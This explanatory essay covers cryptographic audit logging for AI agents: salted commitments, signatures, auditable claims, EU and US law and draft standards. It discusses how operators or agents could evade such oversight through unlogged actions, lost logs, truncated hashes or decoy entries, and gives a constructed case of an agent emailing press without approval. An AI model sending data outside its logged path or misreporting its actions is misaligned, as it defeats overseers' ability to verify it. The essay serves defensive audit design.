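# Letting outside parties verify AI system records without seeing their contents

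## Records, auditors and the basic cryptographic tools

Companies that build or run AI systems (operators) keep records of what those systems do and how staff oversee them. Private audit firms, research groups and regulators (auditors) want to check these records. Their position is awkward because the operator wrote and stores most of the evidence, does not want to disclose it, and may let the auditor read only some of it.

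Cryptography partly solves this problem. An operator can commit to its records on a given date, keep them private, and later prove certain things about them to someone who has never read them. Much of the difficulty is being clear about which things the operator can prove.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. An "independent external auditor" is to assess whether each company's internal controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Much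 of their evidence will be records that the companies keep about themselves.

### The records and why operators keep them private

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor might request from a developer of the most capable AI systems. The list includes system logs, evaluation results (with the prompts, scoring rules and model outputs), summaries of training data, approval emails, decision logs and incident reports. In this setting, a log is an ordered collection of records whose entries are meant to be added but not changed or removed.

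Agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools such as email or a code repository, also produce a log of their actions. A record in this log might contain the agent's name and version, the tool it called, the recipient of the email, the time, and a pointer to any approval the action had. Usually the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes all of this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. The paper's title describes such records as hearsay because anyone who was not there has to rely on the harness's account of what happened.

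Operators have several reasons, most of them legitimate, for not handing over their records. Evaluation files and training data lists can contain trade secrets. Agent logs are full of personal data, and privacy law limits who may see it. An email record, for example, names a sender and a recipient and may quote the message. Detailed security documents would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues add two less obvious reasons. Export controls may bar foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing some material, and an auditor who serves several rival companies could carry information from one to another.

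Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors get little access and largely take the company's statements at face value. These audits take weeks and cost perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, which takes months and costs $1 million or more, auditors examine much more for themselves but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the highest level includes tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure, which makes any later change to the logs detectable. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

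That judgement concerns a whole company under hostile assumptions. The basic cryptography is established and widely available. For example, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, uses signed and linked records and describes the constructions as standard. It is harder to ensure that the right component writes the record and that some proof of it leaves the operator's control early enough.

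### One million records and four questions

Suppose an operator's agents produce one million action records in a quarter, including records of emails to people outside the company. The operator has told its customers that a person approves every such email before it goes out, and an auditor wants to verify this. The operator will not release the log because it contains customers' names, contract terms and details of internal systems.

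The auditor's question combines four separate questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

Hashes and digital signatures expose changes to a record. For example, suppose a manager discovers in March that an agent emailed a journalist in January without approval, and edits the January record to add one. Hashes and signatures would reveal the edit. Merkle trees, which are trees of hashes whose single top value depends on every record below, extend this check to all million records at once.

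An auditor needs evidence of when a record existed, because the operator could have written an unaltered record the night before the audit. One way to provide it is with a trusted timestamp, which is an independent service's signed statement that a given hash existed by a given time. Another is to place the log's top hash somewhere the operator cannot later change it.

The set of records may be incomplete. For example, an agent may have sent an email that was never recorded. To find such an email, the auditor needs a second writer, a party or component outside the operator's or the agent's control that keeps its own account of the same events. A mail gateway run by an outside provider could fill this role.

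A record may be false. For example, it may name someone as the approver of an email that person never saw. Cryptography can do only a little to check this. A signed report from a processor can establish which program ran, and a second party's record can confirm that an approval reached another system, but much of the checking depends on interviews and inspection.

Confidentiality applies to all four. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that every external email in the hidden log has an approval without revealing any of the emails. The proof would apply only to the log the operator committed to, so it would not cover any email that was never logged.

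Financial auditors have long distinguished between occurrence (the events in the books happened) and completeness (the books contain every event). Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, take this distinction from international auditing standards and apply it to AI agents using a constructed case. A firm supplies an agent log in which each entry is signed and includes a hash of the entry before it. Every check passes, and the log shows three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The cryptography on the three surviving entries doesn't help determine which of these happened.

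Papers on agent logging do not always separate the question of whether logged entries were altered from the question of whether every action was logged. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's actions against digitally signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. The claim is reasonable for entries deleted after logging, because a deletion breaks the chain of hashes, but it does not cover actions that bypassed the logging component. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another logging system for agents, defines its guarantee more carefully. Its goals include integrity, ordering, privacy and verification by outsiders, but it explicitly excludes completeness, so the guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also limits its aim to what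 the tools can deliver, which is letting investigators check whether a record still matches what the organisation committed to.

### A hash, a signature and a commitment

Cut down to a single line, the record of one email might look like this:

`email 417 | to: j.ortiz@example.org | approved: N`

Changing the last character to Y turns an unapproved email into an approved one. The auditor cares most about this edit, even though it changes only one character.

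A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, the hash. The same input always gives the same output. Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explanation of public logs for programmers, states the key property of a hash function H, which is that nobody can in practice find two different messages M1 and M2 such that H(M1) = H(M2). The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters, whether the input is the line above or the whole quarter's log. Replacing N with Y changes about half of those bits, in no pattern that would reveal how small the edit was. An auditor who received the hash of the original line in January and receives the edited line in April recomputes the hash and sees that the two do not match. The mismatch proves that something changed, but does not show which character changed or who changed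 it.

The auditor must already hold the hash, or be able to get it from somewhere the operator can't change it, because an operator that stores both the record and its hash can edit the record and recompute the hash. A hash function that is secure today may also be broken by the time a record is needed, such as in a lawsuit fifteen years later. SHA-1, an older function, was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers produced two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* expects SHA-256 to be broken eventually too.

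A digital signature ties a record to whoever vouches for it. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the record's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that exact record and that the holder of the matching private key made it. If someone changes N to Y in the record, the check fails. In the *Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, an auditor verifies each record this way, using the public key of the component that issued it.

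Signatures also help auditors because the signer cannot easily disown them. If an operator signs the N version for one auditor and the Y version for another, and the two auditors compare notes, the operator's only defense is to claim that somebody else got hold of its key. But an operator that holds its own private key can sign the N version, later sign the Y version, destroy the original, and present a record that passes every check. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about whole logs, where the operator may have rewritten a valid chain of signed entries from the beginning if no outside party holds an earlier checkpoint.

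The operator can solve that problem with a commitment, a published value that binds its maker to hidden data without revealing them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare it to a sealed document held by a third party. In January the operator computes a commitment to record 417 and gives it to the auditor, but keeps the record and a small piece of data called the opening key. If the auditor asks in April, the operator hands over the record and the key, and the auditor checks them against the January value. This works because the commitment is binding, meaning nobody can feasibly find a different record and key that would pass the check, and hiding, meaning the auditor learns nothing about the record from the commitment alone.

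A plain hash is enough for binding but not for hiding. In the example record, an outsider who knows the email's number and recipient has only two possibilities left, and can hash the line with N and then with Y to see which result matches. The usual remedy is a salt, random data that the operator mixes in before hashing and reveals only on opening.

Kroll and colleagues explain that commitments have limits. An operator can commit to gibberish, or destroy the opening key once the contents become embarrassing. Everyone can then see that the commitment failed to open, but not why. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents, much as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. This remedy requires somebody with the legal power to apply it. Penalties for refusing to open a commitment also don't catch records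 that were false when written. If the harness wrote Y in January when nobody had approved anything, the commitment to that record still opens correctly.

### Where the policy idea came from

*Accountable Algorithms* came out of a legal debate, older than AI agents, about automated decisions by governments and companies, such as which tax returns to audit, whom to search at an airport, and who gets credit. Many legal scholars wanted transparency, and the obvious way to provide it was to publish the source code. Kroll and colleagues replied that publishing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. It can help tax cheats game the system, and a person affected by a decision still cannot tell whether the published rule produced it.

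They proposed that an agency commit separately to its decision policy, to the data in a case and to the outcome, and publish the commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency could then prove in zero knowledge that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. A court could still order the agency to open all the commitments later. They used the US diversity visa lottery as a worked example. The scheme provides procedural regularity, meaning that the agency applied the same announced rules in every case, but they acknowledged that the rules themselves might still be bad.

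The scheme also works for agent logs, but missing entries are much harder to detect. Someone who enters a visa lottery knows she entered and will notice if no decision comes, whereas an auditor of an agent's log has no list of people expecting entries.

Three years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, moved the discussion to AI developers. Their report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when many companies had published ethical principles but outsiders had little way to tell whether companies followed them. They accepted that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets and personal information, but worried that these concerns give developers an incentive to avoid scrutiny altogether. Their recommendations included outside auditors with privileged access and standards for audit trails, since AI systems at the time lacked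 traceable logs of how people had designed, built and operated them. They also noticed the completeness problem, in a passage on sharing reports of AI incidents. A company that regularly publishes incidents shows that it finds and admits some of them, but it would need another mechanism to show that it had published them all.

Brundage and colleagues used "verifiable claims", the term that stuck, to mean falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They accepted that some important claims would never qualify. "Our agents are safe" is a poor candidate under this definition. "A person approved every email that our agents sent outside the company last quarter" is a much better one, although an auditor would still want to know what counts as approval and whose records would show it.

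## Fixing the claim, the records and who writes them

"Approved" could mean several things at a company whose agents send email. An employee might click a button in the agent's chat window, sign a permission through a separate server, or tell the agent that it may write to one law firm all week. Each leaves a different record, and the click may leave only a log entry written by the agent's own harness. Unless the operator and the auditor agree in advance which kind of approval counts, the operator can choose whichever one its records support.

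Someone has to choose the fields in each record before the agent acts, because cryptography cannot fill in missing information later. Suppose an operator commits in January to a million action records that have no field for an email's recipient. In April the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the records, but cannot tell from them which emails left the company.

### A claim that an auditor can check

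Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed (which the auditor must be able to get from named writers), and the decision rule. They adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work under which a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before taking a job.

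The example is a firm with an agent that summarises a folder of documents and emails files to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". The table shows how that claim becomes checkable. A grant here is a permission issued by an authorization server, a separate program that decides what the agent may do.

| What to fix | The claim after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment needs a grant naming its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
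| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (written by the agent), grant log (authorization server), delivery log (mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | One email with no matching grant contradicts the claim, if the grant log is complete. Support requires a complete delivery log and a valid grant for every email the claim covers. |

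The new claim is weaker than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who had read only the firm's original sentence would probably not guess either change. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval, arguing that people who must confirm every action may start approving without thinking, and that an auditor can still check a batch approval with a clear scope.

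The identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log, so neither log depends on the team running the agent. This guards against an agent, or an agent team, that misreports its own actions. But everyone who writes these records works for the same firm, so an outside auditor has much less protection if the whole company wants to deceive. To guard against that, the auditor would want at least one of these logs to come from another organisation.

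### Three verdicts

For claims that every action of some kind met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts.

A claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the grant may have existed even though it isn't in the log.

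It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.

In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it, so that the operator knows what to record next time.

A claim is much harder to support than to contradict. One bad email contradicts the March claim, but a thousand good ones don't support it if there might be another email that no log captured. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this, which matters most when asking whether the records are complete.

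### The email case, from a configuration file to a lost log

Zhao and colleagues made up the records in this case for teaching, without running an agent. The case shows how the rules work, but it isn't evidence of how often real agents break them.

**State A: configuration only.** The auditor has the list of tools that the agent may use. The list allows the agent to email any domain, although its task involves one outside lawyer, and includes an approval step. This shows what the agent *could* do, but the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration file doesn't record emails. A vendor offers the same kind of evidence when it answers a customer's question about approvals with a screenshot of the settings page.

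In **State B**, three records agree about the email labelled tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that user alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for that recipient and that attachment hash. The agent's record lists the same grant and the time 10:02:14. The mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed an attachment hash that matches the one in the other two records. This email met P-7, but the March claim as a whole remains unsupported until the auditor matches every other delivery in the same way.

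**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** Two days later the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net. Its log for this email, tx-23, contains a confirmation by alvarez in the chat interface but names no grant. The gateway shows the email went out. The server's log is complete for the period when a grant could have been issued, and it contains no grant covering the email. Together, these records contradict the March claim.

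The firm might object that a person did approve this email, because alvarez clicked the button. That would be a reasonable argument under the firm's original sentence, but it fails under P-7, which requires a grant. The record of the click is also weak evidence, because the agent's interface wrote it and it shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under someone's account. Zhao and colleagues quote a draft internet standard for agent permissions, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They caution that the verdict does not show that alvarez didn't mean to send the email, or who is legally responsible for it.

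**State D: a lost server log.** For a later email, tx-31, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in other logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant, exactly as with tx-23, but this time the verdict on the email is undecidable, since the missing grant could have been in the missing log. (The fourth email in the gateway's log, which the signed agent log omits, gets the same verdict for a different reason.)

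States C and D together give a firm a reason to lose its grant log, since a complete log gets it caught and a lost one gets it "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues tell auditors to report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle the question. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst when a commitment fails to open. Doing the same for lost logs would remove the incentive, but it would also punish firms whose storage migrations went wrong. A middle course would be to agree in the decision rule how many missing hours the auditor will tolerate.

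The method also does not cover sampling, which lets financial auditors avoid checking every item, or materiality, which they use to decide which errors are big enough to matter. An auditor facing a million records will need both, but a sample can never fully support a claim about every case. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, though they describe a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

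### Claims about models and evaluations

Besides making claims about an agent's actions, an operator may claim that the deployed agent is the one it documented. To check this, Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor compare identifiers in the run records with the versions in force. The identifiers need to cover the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as the approval step, since changing that step can matter as much as changing the model. However, a July 2026 draft template from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

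Some policies cannot be checked by comparing log fields. Comparing fields can show whether an email had a grant, but whether the email "discloses no identifying information" depends on what its text means, no matter which fields are logged.

Evaluation results need their own decision rule, and here Zhao and colleagues do report measurements. Their benchmark, CatchBench, uses 1,187 configurations from six sources to score methods for spotting agents whose configuration gives them more privileges than their task needs. One method combines five rules based on industry security guidance and gets an overall F1 of 0.654. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.) Its score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source. A useless method that flags every configuration scores 0.601 overall and beats the combined rules on two of the six sources. On the source where the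 combined rules scored 0.961, a rule that reads only the order in which the configuration declares things scores 1.000, so the high scores there reflect how the dataset was built.

An operator could commit to the figure of 0.654, timestamp it and later prove that it never changed, but a buyer would still learn almost nothing about whether the method works. Zhao and colleagues want the claim to include the exact version evaluated and a comparison of the result on each source with a trivial baseline.

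### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law on logging by AI systems, but its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Its record-keeping article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

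Article 12 leaves the contents of the logs largely open. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so it has no equivalent list for an email agent. The biometric logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. That list is quite close to what Zhao and colleagues ask for, because an auditor could use it to check whether anyone verified a particular match.

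Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reprints it in a non-binding guide. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both groups must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, most obviously data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that kept logs for only six months could delete January's records in August, and an auditor who arrived in October would be in State D for all of January.

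None of the three articles requires cryptographic protection. They do not mention hashes, signatures, timestamps or a copy outside the company's control. A plain text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12, although a regulator might well object to it on other grounds.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, though many pages still give August 2026 as their start date. The official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,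 2026). An agent that emails documents for a law firm may fall outside both lists. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation also strengthens official inspection. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its inspectors may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also order operators to retain data and fine them for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. So EU law deals with the confidentiality problem mostly by giving officials the right to see the records, a right that customers and private audit firms don't get. This gives the AI Office the legal power that Kroll and colleagues said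 would be needed if a commitment failed.

### What US state laws require

The best-known US state laws on advanced AI focus on published safety documents and incident reports. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require logs of what agents do, or cryptographic proof that the unredacted version is the one the developer had at the time. Publishing a cryptographic commitment next to each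 redacted document would be an inexpensive way to provide that proof.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the June text may not match what developers must keep now.

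### What the draft standards add

The EU is relying on unfinished technical standards to fill in Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, has been at the final-draft stage since spring 2026. The catalogue entry for its European edition, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), projects publication in June 2027. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one ties it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Its projected publication date is 30 May 2027, which would leave about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

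An auditor should check what a vendor means by "integrity". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of the European draft, defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from an older security standard. AESIA's guide similarly calls for records that are accurate, complete and free of unauthorized changes. Engineers who build hash chains usually mean only that the records haven't been changed. A vendor could therefore claim "log integrity" because it uses a hash chain, and a compliance officer could read the claim as a promise that nothing is missing.

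The European draft has stricter rules than the Act on how long to keep logs. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep its logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also describes traceability as an outsider's ability to reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour from the logs to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. The German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the log protections in an earlier draft of the international standard. It lists persistent storage, secure backups, and rules about who may read, write or delete entries. Third parties may access the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them afterwards. Operators apply these controls to themselves, so an outsider has to trust that they have done so.

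AIMS does require more. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it, and the September 2026 draft states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This binds only those who choose to implement the draft, and the text can still change. Zhao and colleagues also found that the draft's list of seven minimum fields includes the action the agent requested but omits details such as the recipient. A log could therefore follow AIMS and pass every check for tampering, but record only that the agent sent an email, without saying to whom.

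*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that an engineer submitted to the IETF in August, comes closer to naming the writer. If a gateway or other outside component wrote a record, the record must identify that component. Each record must also contain the SHA-256 hash of the one before it. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. The draft is less reliable on the law. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the EU duties, although it was submitted three weeks after their postponement took effect, and it wrongly says that Article 12 contains a requirement to follow recognised standards.

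In high-risk systems, Sharif requires the recording component to write a record before the agent sends a message or changes a database, because a log written afterwards cannot prove that any check took place first. Each record carries a label saying whether it was written before or after the action. But whoever writes the record also writes the label, and the hash chain protects a false label just as well as a true one. To rule out a false label for a particular email, an auditor would need an outside timestamp on the record that is earlier than the mail gateway's delivery time.

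## Committing to records without revealing them

Once the operator and the auditor have agreed on the fields, the operator can commit to each record as soon as the harness writes it. Take record 417 again, the January email to j.ortiz@example.org that nobody approved. The operator:

1. writes the record as bytes in an agreed standard form
2. generates a random 128-bit salt for this record alone
3. hashes the salt and the record together
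4. encrypts the salt and the record, and stores them apart from the log
5. puts the hash in the log and gives the auditor only the hash

To open the record in April, the operator gives the auditor the decryption key. The auditor decrypts the contents, hashes them and checks the result against the January value. The hashes of all million records take up only 32 megabytes, at 32 bytes each.

### One standard byte form

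A hash depends on the exact bytes, and software can write the same facts as bytes in many ways. Both of these lines are valid JSON, a common text format for logs:

`{"to": "j.ortiz@example.org", "approved": false}`

`{"approved":false,"to":"j.ortiz@example.org"}`

The two lines contain the same facts, but their hashes are completely different. An auditor who holds the hash of the first line and receives the second sees the same mismatch that a forged approval would cause. A dishonest operator can also blame the export software when an edited record fails the check.

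*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* therefore treats the choice of byte form as a security matter. It suggests the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for writing JSON in exactly one way, and calls for similar rules on timestamps, redactions and attachments. The gateway described in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which allows or blocks agents' tool calls, sorts field names and removes spaces before hashing. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with a fixed order for field names and one encoding for each number. In its tests, the median time to write an event was 6.0 microseconds with CBOR and 20.3 with plain JSON, but the CBOR events were larger, at 476 bytes compared with 272. The CBOR events also had more structure, so the tests can't separate the effect of the format from that of the extra fields.

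Even a strict format leaves some choices open. The é in "José" can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen. Deterministic CBOR doesn't convert one form into the other, though the paper lists this among the problems it solves, so the recording software has to pick one.

Within one system, an operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the exact bytes it hashed. The problems return when two organisations, such as an agent's operator and an outside mail provider, have to compute the same hash independently.

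### How a bare hash gives the record away

Guessing the approval field of an unsalted record takes at most two tries, and searching much longer lists of possibilities takes little more time. A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, has a billion possible values. A single high-end gaming graphics card computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could try them all in about 0.04 seconds.

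Adding more fields doesn't necessarily stop a rival from guessing a record. Suppose the rival knows an email's number and the day it was sent, and has a list of 5,000 people the firm might write to. If the record contains the recipient, whether the email was approved, and the time to the nearest second, there are 5,000 × 2 × 86,400 = 864 million possible records. The same graphics card would find the right one in under a second.

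Often the recipient of the hashes doesn't need to guess, because it already holds the data that was hashed. Staff at the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, warned companies in July 2024 that hashing personal data doesn't make it anonymous. They cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that allegedly sent Facebook hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. An auditor who also works for the operator's customers could do the same, since it may already hold lists of those customers' staff.

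A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion of those graphics cards would take roughly 400 billion years to try them all against a single guess at the record. RFC 9901, a 2025 IETF standard for digital credentials that people can reveal in part, recommends salts of at least 128 bits. It also requires a new, independently chosen salt for every value, so that learning one salt doesn't help anyone guess another.

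The salt must stay secret until the operator opens the record. Websites, by contrast, usually store a password's salt next to its hash, where it only stops attackers from reusing work across accounts. If an operator stored its salts in the log that way, the rival could include the right salt in each guess and would again have only 864 million possibilities to try.

### Hiding and binding

The commitment to a record *m* is *c* = H(*s* ‖ *m*), where *s* is the salt and ‖ joins two byte strings. The salt has a fixed length, so nobody can later dispute where it ends and the record begins.

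In this notation, binding means that the operator cannot feasibly find a different record *m′* and some salt *s′* that also give *c*. Hiding means that if the outsider chooses any two records of equal length and the operator secretly commits to one of them at random, the outsider can't correctly identify which one noticeably more than half the time. A salted hash is hiding only against people with limited computing power, since someone with unlimited power could try every salt.

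The IETF standard requires only a weaker form of binding than an auditor needs. It was written for credentials such as a digital ID, where a government office makes the commitments and a citizen later reveals some of them. The main danger there is that the citizen finds a false value that fits an existing hash. The standard recommends but does not require protection against an issuer that prepares two values with the same hash in advance. An AI operator both makes the commitment and opens it, so the auditor needs this protection as well.

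If the operator saved space by keeping only 64 bits of each hash, it could write an N version and a Y version of record 417 and try new salts on both until a hash of one matched a hash of the other. It could then show whichever version suited the audit. Finding a match would take about nine billion hashes, which is less than a second of computing on the same card, plus the time to compare the results. With all 256 bits, it would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

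### Opening three records in a thousand

An auditor looking into a complaint may need to read three records out of a thousand. If one key encrypts everything, the operator has to reveal all thousand or none.

*Agent Flight Recorder* solves this with a hierarchy of keys. The operator holds one master secret. From this, a standard one-way function called HKDF produces a key for each batch of records, and from the batch key it produces a key for each record:

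*K*ₜ = HKDF(master, batch number *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, record number *i*)

Anyone with a batch key can compute the record keys below it, but nobody can feasibly compute the batch key from a record key. The operator gives the auditor three record keys. The auditor decrypts those three records and checks each against the hash in its log entry, but cannot read the other 997.

The paper acknowledges that anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can open every record in that batch. The scheme therefore provides selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates and the auditor accepts keys to individual records. With batches of a hundred, as in the paper's main tests, a million records would need 10,000 batch keys, and the master secret would open every record.

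An operator could instead generate a separate random key for each record. Each key would open only one record, and a million 256-bit keys take up just 32 megabytes. But the operator would have to protect and back up a million secrets rather than one.

The paper's commitments might also reveal the contents of short, predictable records. The auditor checks a record by hashing its decrypted contents, and the paper doesn't describe adding a salt. Without one, anyone who has the hash can test a guess at the contents by hashing it. Most of the paper's records are too long and varied to guess, and adding a 16-byte random field to each record before hashing would protect the rest.

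Sometimes even one full record reveals too much. An auditor checking whether anybody approved email 417 may not need to know who received it. The IETF standard gives each field its own salt and hash, and the issuer signs the list of hashes. In an agent log, this would let the operator reveal the approval field and its salt while keeping the recipient hidden. Each log entry would be longer, since it would need one hash per field.

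The auditor should choose which records and fields to open. If the operator chose, it could open a thousand properly approved emails and never open record 417, and every hash would still match.

### What the auditor can still see

Hiding everything about the records makes it harder for an auditor to choose which ones to check. A random sample of 1,000 from a million records has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including record 417. If that record is an email, an auditor who can see which records are emails is much more likely to select it.

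Log entries in *Agent Flight Recorder* show the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity in clear text. The paper describes these structures as containing no sensitive content, but a tool's name can itself be sensitive. In a similar example from the IETF standard, a cancer research institute issues only one kind of credential, for its patient registry, so anyone who sees that a person holds a credential from the institute can infer that the person has cancer. Likewise, a trader who saw that an agent had used a tool called `merger_due_diligence` forty times on a Sunday night could guess that a merger was being considered, even if every document stayed encrypted. One compromise is to show tool names to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement and keep them out of anything public.

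The number of records leaks too. The recorder publishes one value after every fixed number of events, so anyone who counts the values can estimate how busy the agents are, and a sudden gap in publication may reveal an outage. The operator could hide this by publishing at fixed times instead, regardless of the number of events.

The IETF recommends adding decoy hashes when the number of values would reveal something. Decoys work for a credential but are dangerous in an audit log, because an operator asked to open an embarrassing record could claim it was a decoy. It would be safer to commit to padding records that contain the word "padding", so that the operator has to be able to open every entry in the log.

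Exact times can identify a person or a deal, and the IETF suggests rounding them, for instance to the start of the day. But an auditor may need the exact time. In the constructed email case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent acted three seconds after the approval, and an auditor with only the date couldn't tell which came first. The operator can put the rounded time in the log entry and the exact time in the encrypted contents.

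Repeated values are the hardest of these leaks to fix, because auditors rely on them. Without salts, every email to the same address produces the same hash in the recipient field, and an observer can count the emails without learning the address. FTC staff point out that such a hash still works as a persistent identifier. Fresh salts remove the repetition, but they also stop auditors from matching hashes across logs. Zhao and colleagues' check of email tx-19 depended on finding the same attachment hash in three logs. If each writer had added its own salt, the auditor would have seen three unrelated values.

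The writers could instead share a secret key and use a keyed hash. The same attachment then always gives the same output, but outsiders can't compute it. Anyone who can see the logs can still tell when an attachment repeats. Without a keyed hash, the operator has to open the matching entries or prove in zero knowledge that they match.

### Deleting a record and keeping its hash

People can ask a company to delete data about them, and logs contain plenty of such data. Removing a whole record, including its hash, would break a chain of hashes, so the usual solution is to destroy the record's contents and keep the hash.

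Kodathala's gateway does this by clearing the encrypted contents of old rows and marking the rows as redacted. It never removes a row, and it logs each deletion. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover digests of the content and the decisions, rather than the encrypted data. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying the decryption key. The gateway keeps its master key, which could still decrypt an old backup of the database.

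Kodathala describes the erased contents as unrecoverable, which is probably right for a long message if no backup exists. But the digests remain, and the paper describes hashing message content with plain, unsalted SHA-256. Someone could still recover a short message such as "yes, send it" by hashing guesses and comparing the results with its digest. The log also retains the reason for each decision, such as a blocked file path, which can contain somebody's name.

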